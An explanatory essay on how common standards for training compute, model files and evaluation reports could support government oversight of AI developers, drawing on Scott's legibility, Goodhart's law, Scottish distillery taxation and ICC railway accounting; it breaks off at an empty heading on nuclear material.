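# Technical standards for compute, model formats and evaluation reporting as a basis for central oversight of AI developers

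## How a common standard lets one authority oversee many producers

A technical standard is an agreed rule for how to make, measure or describe something. Governments have long used standards to supervise industries made up of many firms, because an official can add up or compare figures from twenty firms only if all twenty counted the same thing in the same way. Public bodies in Brussels, Washington and London face the same difficulty with artificial intelligence (AI). They want to know how powerful large AI models are and how the companies that build them, which are spread across several countries, keep them safe. Each company has its own way of counting the computing work behind a model, its own file layout for the finished product and its own way of describing tests, so an authority cannot compare the documents it collects without a common standard.

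### Models, compute and tests

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. The developer sets the weights by training the model. In pre-training, the developer runs the model on a very large body of text and other data, adjusting the weights a little at a time. Later stages, such as fine-tuning, adjust them further using narrower material. The finished weights are stored in files, and anyone who has the files can copy them or train the weights further to make a different model. This makes it harder for an authority to keep track of which model is which.

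Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in FLOP, short for floating-point operations (a floating-point number is roughly a computer's version of a decimal). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a law and technology journal, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. In this comparison, FLOP per second is the car's speed, and it describes chips rather than models. A cluster of chips running at 10²⁰ FLOP per second would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10²⁶ FLOP.

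An evaluation tests what a model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that any developer can run. MMLU, an older benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The software around the model during the test, called the harness, supplies the prompts and any tools or memory, and scores the answers. The same weights can produce quite different scores if one laboratory's harness lets the model run code and try again after an error while another's takes the first answer, even when both laboratories report their results accurately.

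### Three kinds of standard

In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi give the narrow definition of a standard used by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC: a document of rules for common and repeated use, agreed by consensus and approved by a recognised body. More loosely, a standard is any rule from an expert body that firms follow in law or in practice. The looser definition suits the history of oversight better, since regulators often wrote the rules themselves. Under either definition, a standard can set how producers measure, how they format their files, or what they disclose.

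A measurement standard is an agreed rule for what to count and how. Training compute had no such standard when *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* was published. Estimates usually count only the final pre-training run, which produces the released model, and omit test runs and fine-tuning. The European Union's AI Act counts more, including the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic (computer-generated) training data. Two developers who did identical work but counted compute differently could therefore report, for example, 8 × 10²⁴ and 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, one below the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ and the other above it.

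A format standard fixes the structure of a file or record, so that one reader can process what many producers supply. The obvious example for AI is a common layout for weight files, which could let an inspector open any developer's model with the same program. An existing standard, ISO/IEC 19941, helps models, data and cloud services work across different systems. But Roberts and Ziosi see comparatively little demand for such standards outside the open-source community. Rival AI companies can prosper even if their models are incompatible, unlike railway companies that join their tracks and so need a single gauge.

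A reporting standard lists what a producer must disclose, to whom, when and in what detail. A 2026 article in AI Frontiers proposes one called "model deployment cards", on which developers would report how their AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) behave after release.

Firms adopt some of these standards more readily than others. They need little prompting to adopt a standard that makes products work together, because it widens the market, but they usually need outside pressure to adopt one that limits harm to other people, such as a pollution standard. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards and heard that adoption of the international ones was low, with a few exceptions such as ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI within an organisation. Nobody publishes data on who follows which standard, so the interviews are about the best evidence available. They focused on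 fairness in language models, so applying them to compute or safety testing is an inference, though the argument about incentives applies readily there too. A law can supply the pressure. In the EU, a company that follows certain European standards will be presumed to comply with the AI Act, which makes following these voluntary standards the easiest way to obey the law.

### Seven steps from a standard to oversight

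Writing a good standard gets an authority only part of the way. Seven things have to work before it can oversee anyone.

1. Define. The authority settles what falls under the rule: what counts as a model, a training run, an incident. Where the definition is vague, producers can leave things out in good faith. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* describes a duty to report incidents that hinges on one definition. OpenAI did not report an incident of May 2026 involving RubyGems, a public repository of software packages, and LawAI puts this down at least partly to legal uncertainty about what the duty covers.
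2. Measure. Producers put a figure on the thing by the same method. Without that, the authority gets numbers in the same unit that mean different things, which is arguably worse than getting none, because they invite comparison.
3. Identify. Each figure has to belong to one producer, one model and one version. Werbach, in *Agents, Inc*, points to company registration, securities identifiers and business numbers as the systems that did this job for commerce. If identification fails, two reports on one model look like two models, and an official investigating an accident cannot find the report that described the model involved.
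4. Report. The information reaches the authority, on time and in enough detail. *AI Model Registries* (2024) described governments as dependent on whatever developers chose to volunteer. An authority in that position learns what producers are happy for it to learn.
5. Combine. Officials put the reports side by side and look for totals, trends and outliers. When they cannot, they may understand every document in the building and still have no picture of the industry.
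6. Check. Someone compares the declaration with evidence that the declarer does not control. Honest firms get figures wrong too: Twitter overstated its daily users for three years in a row, by up to 1.9 million a quarter, as Rinehart (2024), in *James C. Scott, Legibility, and the Omnipresence of Tech*, recounts. Checking reports also does nothing about activity that nobody reported, which takes a separate search.
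7. Act. The authority needs the legal power, the staff and the will to respond: to ask further questions, order a change, impose a fine or stop a release. Without them it is a well-informed spectator.

Later steps cannot correct errors made in earlier ones. If the definition behind a compute figure leaves out half the work, even the most thorough audit will show only whether the developer added up the rest correctly.

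Three public bodies matter most for the largest models, and they differ mainly in their legal power over developers. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, which provides for fines and compulsory requests for information. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Department of Commerce, and the UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government's science and technology ministry. Both test models by agreement with the developers and have no legal power to compel them.

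### Legibility, and what it costs

These standards create what the political scientist James C. Scott called legibility, which means simplifying a varied society so that a central authority can read it. Early modern officials knew very little about the people they ruled. Scott writes in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), an essay for Cato Unbound, that the bushel differed from place to place, and that local elites preserved the confusion because it protected them from demands from above. Names were also a problem. When Florence tried in 1427 to record the names and wealth of all its inhabitants, a third of households in the city declared a second name and only a tenth in the countryside did. The census failed, largely because people stalled.

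The main example in Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) is forestry in Prussia and Saxony, where from about 1765 to 1800 officials tried to work out how much wood, and so how much revenue, the state's forests could yield each year. They had been dividing a forest into equal plots and cutting one a year, but they could learn little about yield this way because the big trees grew unevenly and the maps were poor. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann instead sent assistants in a line through a sample plot with boxes of coloured nails, one colour for each of five sizes of tree. They put a nail in every tree, and Beckmann counted the nails left over to work out how many trees of each size the plot held. Mathematicians then calculated the volume of timber in a standard tree, the *Normalbaum*, for each size. With the resulting tables, a forester could estimate the yield of a whole forest from his desk.

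The foresters then began to grow forests that matched the tables. They cleared the underbrush and planted a single species, often Norway spruce, all of one age and in straight rows. For one generation of trees, which might take eighty years to mature, the supply of wood recovered and profits rose. But peasants lost the grazing, food and medicines that the old forest had given them, none of which appeared in the tables. The second generation of spruce grew badly, because the first had relied on soil that the old mixed forest had built up, and uniform stands were vulnerable to storms and pests. Scott quotes an estimate that production fell by 20 to 30 percent.

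Scott warns that an authority that relies on a simplified picture of the world will be tempted to remake the world to match it, and that whatever the picture left out may turn out to have been supporting the rest. He calls the story a parable, and one case that he picked because it ended badly cannot show how often such schemes fail. By his own account, felling had already badly damaged many of the old forests. The damage in his parable came with the replanting, and this matters for AI. A form for reporting test results is like the nails used to count the trees. Trouble would start if developers shaped their models around the form, training them to do well on the few tests an authority asks about while other qualities slipped. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025) argues more generally that standard metrics make some information legible and, in doing so, make other information illegible.

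Scott's critics mostly accept his account of the dangers of legibility, the state's ability to see what its people are doing, but doubt that anyone can do without it. The economist Brad DeLong's reply in Cato Unbound, *Perhaps. And Sometimes* (2010), uses the case of the emperor Justinian, who complained in 542 that great landlords were hiring away his soldiers as private enforcers. One such landlord, Flavius Apion, had also headed the emperor's own bureaucracy. Justinian could not see what went on in the countryside, and this did not obviously benefit the tenants there. One of them, though legally free, called himself a slave in a letter to Apion. DeLong argues that a state cannot restrain the powerful if it cannot see what they are doing, but he agrees with Scott that a state that can see may still blunder or turn on its people.

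Courts need legibility as much as ministries do. Levy (2010), a political theorist who admires Scott, observes that even John Locke's limited state, which settles disputes over land, needs excellent maps. Hadfield (2026) proposes registering the most advanced AI models as legal infrastructure of this sort. In *No taxation without informational foundation*, vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer (2023) combined cross-country statistics with histories of Argentina and Chile and found that states with accurate information about their people and economies raise revenue more effectively. Revenue is a measure of what a state can do, not of whether its citizens are better off. Scott himself grants in his 2010 essay that any intervention, including paying benefits to disabled people, requires some information of this kind. Henry Farrell, in *High Modernism made our world*, finds Scott much stronger on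 what goes wrong than on what to do instead.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

If some simplification is unavoidable, the choice of what to measure matters a lot. Authorities often pick a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for the one they care about. From the 1790s into the twentieth century, France taxed houses by their number of doors and windows, which an assessor could count from the street and which closely tracked the size of the house. Peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible. The treasury made up the lost revenue by raising the rate per opening, so its accounts looked sound, but according to Scott, living in those dark, airless houses affected people's health for more than a century.

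This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Once something people want depends on a measure, they try to raise their score on it, and the measure stops tracking what it used to track.

Training compute is a proxy for how capable, and so how dangerous, a model may be. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes its advantages: a developer can estimate it before training starts, an outsider can in principle verify it afterwards, and large amounts cost so much that a threshold spares universities and small firms. More compute also lowers a model's error rate quite smoothly, but practical abilities improve less predictably. Early versions of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when the scores jumped. The article therefore recommends using compute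 only as a filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny.

A compute threshold can also become outdated even if no one tries to evade it. The same article cites research estimating that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, the compute needed to train a given model falls by a factor of sixteen in three years, so a model that once needed 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 6 × 10²³. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) adds that rules based on the scale of pre-training become less effective as progress comes from other sources. Developers could also evade the threshold deliberately. If a rule counted only the final pre-training run, a developer just above the threshold could shift work into fine-tuning, declare a smaller number and release an equally capable model.

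## Taxing Scottish distillers by the size of their stills, 1786–1823

In 1786 Parliament began to tax distillers in the Scottish Lowlands on the size of their stills instead of on the spirit they made. A still is a vessel for boiling wash, a weak fermented liquor made from grain, to drive off and collect the alcohol. Its size seemed a fair proxy for output, but within a few years the distillers had rebuilt their stills and size was no longer a good guide to how much they made. *An Economic History of the Distilling Industry in Scotland 1750-1914* (Glen, 1969) follows the episode through the parliamentary papers of the time.

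### Why the Excise measured the still

The Excise, the department that collected the tax, had first based it on the liquor itself. Until 1784 its officers surveyed the wash and the spirit, and charged duty on the presumption that 100 gallons of wash made 15 gallons of spirit. Distillers actually got 20, and the officers could seize the surplus. An Act of 1784 moved the tax onto the wash, at 5 pence a gallon, and raised the presumed yield to 20. Lowland distillers responded by adding a sugary mixture called "bub", whose recipe they kept secret, to their wash so that each taxed gallon would make more spirit.

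Policing all this meant putting officers in the distilleries. In early 1786 the distillers were complaining of "watchmen placed in their still houses night and day". Landowners supported them because tenants paid their rents by selling barley to distillers. Wellcome Collection's *Distilling industries* lists a set of resolutions from that year in which Scotland's "landed interest" asked for an annual licence on each still, charged according to its capacity. Parliament agreed in July, and the Lowland distillers thanked the landowners in newspaper advertisements. An officer could measure a still in one visit, so the distillers no longer had watchmen in their still houses.

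The licence cost 30s a year for each gallon the still could hold. According to Glen, officials assumed that a distiller worked off a still (boiled it out and emptied it) once every 24 hours, and expected the charge to come to about 6d per gallon of spirit. Thirty shillings is 360 pence, so this implies about 60 gallons of spirit a year for each gallon of still capacity. The yield in the 1784 Act, a fifth of a gallon of spirit from each gallon of wash, gives the same figure over 300 working days.

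### Shallow stills and rising rates

A distiller now paid the same for a still however often he used it, so the Lowland firms built small, wide, shallow stills that exposed as much of the liquid as possible to the furnace. One was only three or four inches deep. Some distillers saved more time by heating the wash before it went into the still, which the Excise regarded as fraud.

Reports of how fast the distillers worked vary widely. The parish minister recorded that stills at Kilbagie in Clackmannan, one of the largest distilleries in the country until it failed in 1788, were worked four times a day. In the 1790s the account of Kirkcaldy parish, in Fife, alleged that some men could charge a still 25 times in 24 hours. Glen cites the most extreme case from the parliamentary inquiry of 1798–99, published as the House of Commons' *Reports respecting the distilleries in Scotland*. Workers emptied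 and refilled an eight-gallon still in under five minutes. At that pace they would have worked it off 288 times in a full day and night, though it is hard to believe that anyone did.

Parliament responded by raising the licence duty. The table gives each Lowland rate and the equivalent duty per gallon of spirit, first at the one discharge a day the Excise had assumed and then at the 25 alleged in Kirkcaldy. The calculations assume that each gallon of still capacity produced 60 gallons of spirit a year at the slower speed and 1,500 at the faster.

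| Year | Licence per gallon of still | Tax per gallon of spirit, 1 discharge a day | Tax per gallon of spirit, 25 discharges a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1786 | 30s | 6d | 0.24d |
| 1788 | £3 | 1s | 0.48d |
| 1793 | £9 | 3s | 1.4d |
| 1795 | £18 | 6s | 2.9d |
| 1797 | £54 | 18s | 8.6d |

Under the first licence, a distiller who reached 25 discharges a day would have paid about a farthing (a quarter of a penny) a gallon, where Parliament had intended sixpence. By 1797 the licence was 36 times higher, and the same distiller would have paid roughly what Parliament had intended. But anyone who still worked at the speed Parliament had assumed would have owed 18s a gallon, when licensed whisky sold for about 1s 9d a quart, or 7s a gallon. This was an example of Goodhart's law in which each correction added to the problem, because raising the licence to catch up with fast distillers made it harder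 for slow ones to stay in business without copying them.

The Kirkcaldy figure was perhaps not very typical. Another estimate from the 1790s put Fife's output at just over 200,000 gallons a year and the duty on it at £21,852, or about 2s 1½d per gallon of spirit. If every still in the county had been running 25 times a day, the duty at the rates of 1793 or 1795 would have been no more than 3d a gallon. However, *The Fifth Report Fees, Gratuities, Perquisites Ireland*, from parliamentary commissioners in 1807, describes a licence that lapsed once a distiller had made 2,025 gallons of spirit for each gallon of still. That is nearly 34 times the 60 gallons assumed in 1786, and such a high limit makes sense only if somebody expected distillers to approach it. Speeds probably differed widely between firms, in which case no single rate per gallon of still could have been right for all of them.

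In 1788 Parliament stopped using still capacity as the basis for taxing spirit sent to England. Until then, this spirit had carried an extra duty of 2s a gallon on top of the licence, to bring the total up to the English duty of 2s 6d. The two matched only if the licence cost the distiller 6d a gallon. London distillers protested that the Scots were underselling them, and Parliament exempted spirit for the English market from the licence and charged the full 2s 6d on arrival. Several of the largest Lowland firms stopped payment that year, although Glen also blames the failure of their London agents and a fragile credit network. Parliament kept the tax on capacity for spirit drunk in Scotland.

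Fast distilling also made the whisky taste worse, because solid matter in the wash burned onto the bottom of the still. Parish ministers wrote of a flood of cheap and noxious liquor. Whisky from unlicensed stills sold well even though it cost nearly twice as much, because it tasted better. Fast distilling also used about 50% more grain a year than normal working.

### The Highland line

Highland distillers paid a lower rate, on the ground that their grain was poorer and their fuel scarcer. In 1786 they paid 20s per gallon of still capacity, on stills of no more than 40 gallons, and in return they could not sell in the Lowlands. The separate rate required a boundary across Scotland. In Elgin it ran along the street, so people on the south side could have small stills at the lower rate and their neighbours on the north side could not. The boundary was recorded only as a rough mark on a small-scale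 map, and a collector at Stirling reported in 1797 that it was difficult to fine anyone for crossing it because its position was uncertain.

By then the Lowland licence was £54 and the two Highland ones £9 and £6 10s, so carrying whisky south was very profitable. John Stein, a Lowland distiller, told the parliamentary inquiry that Highland spirit had swamped the market and that firms like his had stopped work months before their licences ran out. He had every reason to exaggerate, but others at a meeting in Edinburgh gave similar accounts of Perth, Glasgow and Greenock. Many of the sellers had never taken out a licence, so the Excise learned nothing about their stills by measuring the licensed ones.

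### From the still back to the spirit

The Commons committee of 1798–99 could only estimate Scotland's consumption of spirits as somewhere between 2.4 million gallons and at least 3.4 million. It proposed keeping a licence but checking it against output. Officers would survey every stage of the work, test samples with instruments and keep an account of the spirit produced. Distillers would make their own returns on oath, and the two sides would settle the balance at set intervals. The committee believed that only the licence and the survey together would secure the revenue.

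One of its reports considered a combined still and steam engine that Edmund Cartwright had built. The report, as Glen quotes it, pointed out that the engine would help officers detect fraud because it would show when the still was at work.

Parliament seems to have withdrawn the capacity tax in stages and in places brought it back, as Glen gives three different dates for the end of the still licence (1799, 1802 and 1817). In 1799 a duty of just under 5s on each gallon of spirit made for home consumption replaced the main Lowland charge. But for years afterwards the law also relied on another proxy, a presumed yield of spirit from the wash. Under an Act of 1814, a distiller had to produce 18 gallons of spirit from every 100 gallons of unfermented liquor, and paid 9s 8d for each gallon he fell short. To reach 18 he had to use a much stronger wash than he liked, which made the whisky worse.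 Woodbine Parish, the chairman of the Scottish Board of Excise, admitted in 1816 that nobody could make good whisky on that formula.

Taxing the spirit itself required a common way to measure strength. A gallon of strong spirit can be watered down into two gallons of weak, so a duty on plain gallons would reward distillers for making it strong. Officers used a hydrometer, a weighted float that sinks deeper the more alcohol there is, since alcohol is lighter than water. Under the *Spirits (Strength Ascertainment) Act, 1818*, the legal strength of all spirits in the United Kingdom was whatever an officer measured with Sikes's hydrometer. Liquids also become less dense as they warm up, so the officer needed a table to correct for temperature. The Act named the official table, which the Chancellor of the Exchequer had signed and lodged with the Excise commissioners, so that nobody could argue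 from a rival one. Sugar makes spirit denser, so it appears weaker on the hydrometer, and the Act made spirit sweetened for that purpose liable to forfeiture. The Spirits Act of 1880, in the Irish Statute Book, still defined "proof", the reference strength for the duty, by Sikes's instrument.

The Excise Act of 1823 combined these measures with a duty that distillers could afford. It set a licence fee of £10 whatever the size of the still, and a duty of a little over 2s 4d on each gallon of spirit at proof strength. The Inverness Courier estimated that the combined duty on malt and spirit had fallen from 22s to 9s per Scots gallon, which was about three times the size of the English gallon. The Act also let distillers make a weaker wash and store their spirit in a warehouse before paying duty. According to Hansard, a defender of the bill told the Commons that its sole object was to make the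 rules and the collection of duty uniform in Ireland and Scotland.

Because output was measured the same way everywhere, officials could compare firms. *An Account of the Number of Gallons of Wash distilled*, a parliamentary return for 1826–27, lists distillers by name with their wash, its density before and after fermentation, and the proof spirit they got from it. M'Kie and Company of Stranraer made 10,797 gallons of spirit from 119,420 gallons of wash, or about nine gallons per hundred. Under the rule of 1814, the firm would have owed a penalty on another nine gallons per hundred that it never made. Fermentation turns sugar into alcohol and makes the wash less dense, so an officer could also use the drop in density to estimate roughly how much spirit to expect. A firm hiding spirit would show an unusually low yield for that drop.

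A distiller could nonetheless divert some of the spirit as it came off the still, before anyone had measured it. The spirit safe was meant to prevent this. It was a locked case with glass sides through which the spirit ran on its way to the receiving vessel. The stillman could watch the flow, test it and direct it from outside, but could not draw any off. Glen places the first one at Port Ellen, a distillery on Islay built in 1825, where it was in use for some years before the Excise adopted it widely, although the safe is often described as part of the 1823 reform.

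### Officers and smugglers

Measuring output meant bringing back the officers whom the distillers had been glad to lose in 1786. Officers had to gauge the wash, test the spirit and hold the keys in every distillery for as long as it was working. There were 87 licensed distilleries in 1799 and 111 in 1823, and Glen counts about 245 in 1825, so the work of supervision roughly doubled in two years.

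The older system had also been expensive to enforce. In 1816 the duties and fines from the Highlands barely covered the cost of collecting them. A contemporary quoted in Perthshire Diary, a local history site, counted eleven resident officers in one district, plus others sent to check their work, and illicit distilling was still growing. The officers were searching for hidden stills in the glens. After 1823 more distillers worked in known places and had reason to let an officer in.

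Legal output rose from 3.3 million gallons in 1822 to 8.2 million in 1825. Some of the increase was new drinking and some went to England, but a good part must have come from distillers who had previously worked in secret. Just before the reform, a commission of inquiry found that duty was paid on 2.4 million gallons a year, while it believed Scots were drinking about 5 million. George Smith of Glenlivet, who had been distilling on his farm without a licence, took one out, and his neighbours threatened him for it. In 1825 smugglers burned down a licensed distillery near Aberdeen. Ten years after the Act, officers were detecting 692 illicit stills and similar offences a year across Scotland, and by the end of the century fewer than 20. Detections depend on how hard officers look, so the growth in legal output is better evidence that illicit distillers began working legally.

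Better measurement was only part of the reason smuggling fell. The duty had dropped by more than half, which removed much of the profit in smuggling, and stills of 40 gallons were now legal, which let small producers join the trade. An Act of 1822 had brought in heavy fines, including £200 for possessing a still that the Excise had not gauged. When magistrates in Banffshire would not impose the minimum penalties, the Excise took the cases to a higher court in Edinburgh, which fined offenders at least £100 each. Landowners who had once tolerated their tenants' distilling began to evict them for it. Each of these changes would probably have reduced smuggling even under the old licence.

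The capacity tax had led distillers to look for faster ways to distil, and they kept looking after it was abolished. In 1826 Robert Stein, of the same Lowland distilling family, invented a still that ran continuously, taking in wash as it produced spirit. Under the 1797 licence it would have been ideal for avoiding tax, because it never needed emptying. Glen reports that officials who examined it in the 1830s found it "quite unobjectionable" for revenue purposes. By then they taxed the spirit itself, so it did not matter to them how fast a still produced it.

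## Uniform accounts for American railways

A railway's profit was calculated from the company's own books, and the result depended on how the clerks had sorted their entries. No instrument could check it the way an excise officer's hydrometer could test a distiller's spirit. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to stop railways charging unfair rates on traffic between states. To judge whether a rate was reasonable, the Commission had to know what it cost to run the trains and how much the company had invested in its property, but railways differed over which spending counted as running costs and which as investment.

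### Annual reports that officials could not compare

Section 20 of the 1887 Act allowed the Commission to require annual reports and to set a date by which all railways were to have a uniform system of accounts, "as near as may be". By 1906 the Commission had still not enforced the provision on uniform accounts, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kansas City Southern Railway Company v. United States of America* (1913). Henry Carter Adams, an economist at the University of Michigan, ran the Commission's statistical and accounting work from 1887 to 1911. In *Administrative Supervision of Railways under the Twentieth Section* (1908), he called the original section ineffective. Two railways could use the same heading in their reports, such as "operating expenses", to mean different things.

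The railways had standardised many other things voluntarily. Adams (1918) explains in *American Railway Accounting* that they wanted to pass freight from line to line without reloading it, so they needed similar cars and, to some extent, similar track. Their officials had also formed more than a hundred associations to compare methods. But railways could exchange cars without agreeing on accounting rules, such as whether to treat a new bridge as an expense or an investment.

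### What Congress added in 1906

In June 1906 Congress let the Commission set maximum rates after a hearing and greatly strengthened its control over railway accounts. Section 7 of the U.S. Congress' *An Act To amend an Act entitled "An Act to regulate commerce"* (1906), better known as the Hepburn Act, allowed the Commission to prescribe the form of every account, record and memorandum that a railway kept, including its traffic records. The Commission's examiners could inspect all of them. A railway could keep only the accounts that the Commission had prescribed or approved, so it could not show the examiners one set of books and run the business from another.

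A company that filed its annual report late owed $100 a day, and one that kept its books in the wrong form or shut out an examiner owed $500 a day. Anyone who wilfully made a false entry, destroyed a record or kept unapproved accounts faced a fine of $1,000 to $5,000, one to three years in prison, or both. To protect the companies, Congress also set a prison term of up to two years for examiners who disclosed what they had read without an order from the Commission or a court. The Commission's powers went further than the European AI Office's power to request documents from AI developers, because the Commission also decided how railways laid out their ledgers.

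The Interstate Commerce Commission had a lot of help in writing its uniform accounts. Starting in 1906, it spent nearly three years studying how the main railways kept their books, and it sent draft classifications to their executives and to a committee of the Association of American Railway Accounting Officers. The association had members from practically every important railway in the country. The Commission also published rulings on questions about the new account headings. *American Methods of Railway Accounting* (Chapman, 1908) reports that the association had approved most of the answers in the first bulletin.

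Adams insisted that uniformity had to begin with the field notes and vouchers. He thought a total built up from a million entries was worthless unless someone could check it step by step against the originals. Railways already had a useful cross-check for freight, because the sending and receiving stations each reported the waybill, the record of the shipment, to the auditor. One railway accountant told Adams that the purpose was to "get the money" and that a correct record was incidental. Where both stations belonged to the same company, the cross-check protected the company from its own agents, but it could not have exposed fraud by the company itself, which the Commission needed its examiners to find.

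### One renewal of track, four different profits

Suppose a railway takes in $1,000,000 in a year and spends $700,000 on everything except replacing a worn stretch of track with heavier rails, which costs another $100,000. The old track cost $50,000 to lay, and laying the same light track again would cost $70,000 at current prices. The accountant can book the $100,000 as an operating expense, which reduces this year's profit, or as an investment, which adds to the recorded cost of the railway's property, or split it between the two.

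| Treatment of the $100,000 | Operating expense | Added to property | Reported profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All expense | $100,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| All investment | $0 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Original cost of the old track as expense | $50,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Current cost of the same light track as expense | $70,000 | $30,000 | $230,000 |

The company spends the same money and lays the same rails in every case, but its profit is 50 percent higher in the second row than in the first. A railway that wanted to pay a dividend or sell shares therefore had a reason to record the work as an investment. In a dispute over rates, either entry could help the company. An expense raised the costs that rates had to cover that year, while an investment raised the sum on which the company could claim a return in every later year.

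The Commission chose the last row. Adams explains that a railway had to maintain its property out of revenue, so the cost of replacing the old track like for like was an expense, and only the improvement was an investment. The same rule applied when it replaced wooden ties (the beams under the rails) with metal ones. He thought the choice between original and current prices was a matter of policy that accounting principles could not settle. Companies regarded current prices as prudent, and the public liked them because they made it harder to inflate the recorded investment.

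At first the Commission also set a minimum of $200, below which any improvement counted as an expense. Adams came to think this did more harm than good, because managers could plan the same work to fall above or below the minimum, as they preferred. The minimum was gone by the time his book came out in 1918.

### Two challenges in the Supreme Court

The first challenge to reach a decision came from shipping companies on the Great Lakes. The Act covered them because they carried some freight jointly with railways, but this joint traffic brought in less than a fifth of the Goodrich Transit Company's gross earnings and under one percent of the White Star Line's revenue. The White Star Line also owned two amusement parks and objected to accounting for those as well. A lower court limited the Commission's orders to the joint traffic.

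In *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Goodrich Transit Co.* (1912), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling, with two justices dissenting. A ship carried joint freight and local freight on the same voyage with the same crew, so nobody could sensibly separate the costs. The Commission also had to see the rest of the business to check that the company was not hiding forbidden practices there or charging one branch with another's expenses. The companies argued that Congress had no power over their trade within a single state. The Court replied that "the requiring of information concerning a business is not regulation of that business". It also held that Congress had not given away its lawmaking power, because it had set general rules and left the Commission to fill in the details.

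The Kansas City Southern objected to how it had to account for abandoned track. Its main line ran 786 miles from Kansas City to the Gulf of Mexico, over grades too steep for its growing traffic. It could lower the grade at six places by digging and filling along the existing line, for an estimated $1,230,000, or by building short stretches of new line on adjacent land, for $629,000. It chose the new line and paid for it with bonds. The Commission's rules then required it to estimate the cost of replacing the six abandoned stretches and charge that sum, $386,484, to operating expenses. Only the remainder, a little over $200,000, counted as an addition to its property.

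The company could pay its preferred shareholders only out of the current year's earnings, and the charge came to nearly half their $840,000 annual dividend. The company argued that a power over the form of accounts did not extend to their substance. It also argued that the old line had been a necessary step towards the new one, so its cost should stay on the books as part of the "cost of progress".

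The U.S. Supreme Court rejected both arguments. It reasoned that standard headings would be useless if "operating expenses" covered different things at different railways, and that Congress had wanted all the accounts "to speak a common language". An abandoned line had lost its value, and proper accounts had to record that loss. The justices saw some merit in the company's further argument that the loss should come out of past profits instead of current ones, but they would not overrule the Commission on such a point as long as it acted fairly and within its powers.

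As a side effect, the rule could make a more expensive method look better in the accounts. Had the company done the work along the old line, at nearly twice the cost, it could have booked the whole amount as investment and reported a higher profit. The Court presumed that directors would choose on engineering and financial grounds and would not pick a worse method for the sake of the accounts. The Kansas City Southern had picked the cheaper method, but it claimed to have arranged its borrowing before the rules came out, so its choice is weak evidence of what other railways did afterwards. A railway could ask the Commission for permission to spread the charge over several years.

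### What the property was worth

As Gordon points out in *Hepburn Act 34 Stat. 584 (1906)*, Congress had not said in 1906 what made a rate reasonable. The courts therefore kept applying *Smyth v. Ames*, an 1898 Supreme Court decision that entitled a railway to a fair return on the value of the property it used to serve the public. Uniform accounts could show what a railway had spent since 1907, but not what its land, track and stations had cost decades earlier, let alone what they were now worth.

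Often nobody knew what a line had originally cost to build. Contractors and small local companies had built most of the lines that later made up the big systems, and the federal government had no authority over these builders. A railway that bought such a line recorded the price it paid, which might cover shares and franchises as well as track. Adams doubted that even 30 percent of the original construction records in New England still existed. The Commission required railways that bought lines after 1907 to obtain the seller's records or certified copies, but for older purchases the best available figure was an engineer's estimate.

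In the Valuation Act of 1913, Congress ordered the Commission to value the railways' property directly. Adams expected that the results would finally let accountants divide the old purchase prices among bridges, ballast, workshops and other assets. The appraisal was still under way when he finished his book in February 1918.

Appraisal also undid some of the good that the accounts had done. In the example above, light track had risen in price from $50,000 to $70,000. Under the Commission's rule the extra $20,000 went into operating expenses, so shippers paid for it through their rates, and the old track stayed in the property account at $50,000. An appraiser using current prices would value it at $70,000, and the railway could then claim a return on the $20,000 as well. Adams wrote that the public lost the benefit of the rule once an appraised value replaced the recorded investment in rate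 cases, and he called *Smyth v. Ames* an "unfortunate decision".

### Whose system was it?

Early writers disagreed about how much the Commission had contributed. Hooper (1916), in *The Accounting System Prescribed for Railroads By the Interstate Commerce Commission*, traced the whole system to accounts that Thomas Messler had introduced on a Pennsylvania line shortly after 1862. Hooper, an editor at the trade paper Railway Age Gazette, wrote that the Commission and Adams had "originated nothing of importance". But the economist Frank Haigh Dixon dedicated *Railroads and Government* (1922) to Adams's memory and declared the nation "immeasurably in his debt".

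Hooper may well have been right about the system's origins, but they do not make it the railways' own. By his account, Messler wanted to see a company's results and finances, whereas the Commission wanted to know the cost of the company's assets and of the service it provided, which a regulator of rates needs to know. The government also could not learn anything about other railways from a single railway's bookkeeping until they all had to use the same method and open their books.

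Uniform accounts also offered the railways some benefits. Adams expected them to make railway securities more stable. *President Theodore Roosevelt's "Decoration Day" Speech About the Railroads (May 30, 1907)* quotes his promise that every honestly managed railway would gain from federal regulation. The treatment of abandoned track was partly a concession. In the Kansas City case, the government's lawyers told the U.S. Supreme Court that the Commission meant to "allow an indulgence to the railroads" by letting them justify higher rates until they had paid off what they abandoned. But the company had gone to court to escape that rule.

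*From Rate Regulation to Financial Control*, a business historian's paper covering 1887 to 1933, treats the accounts as an instrument of public policy. On this reading, the Commission first used them to make rates fairer and to narrow the gap between its knowledge and the railways'. In the 1920s it became more ambitious and used figures on the companies' rates of return to curb speculation in their securities, encourage regional mergers and govern their finances. It gave this up in the 1930s, when the approach proved ineffective in the Great Depression.

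## Accounting for nuclear material

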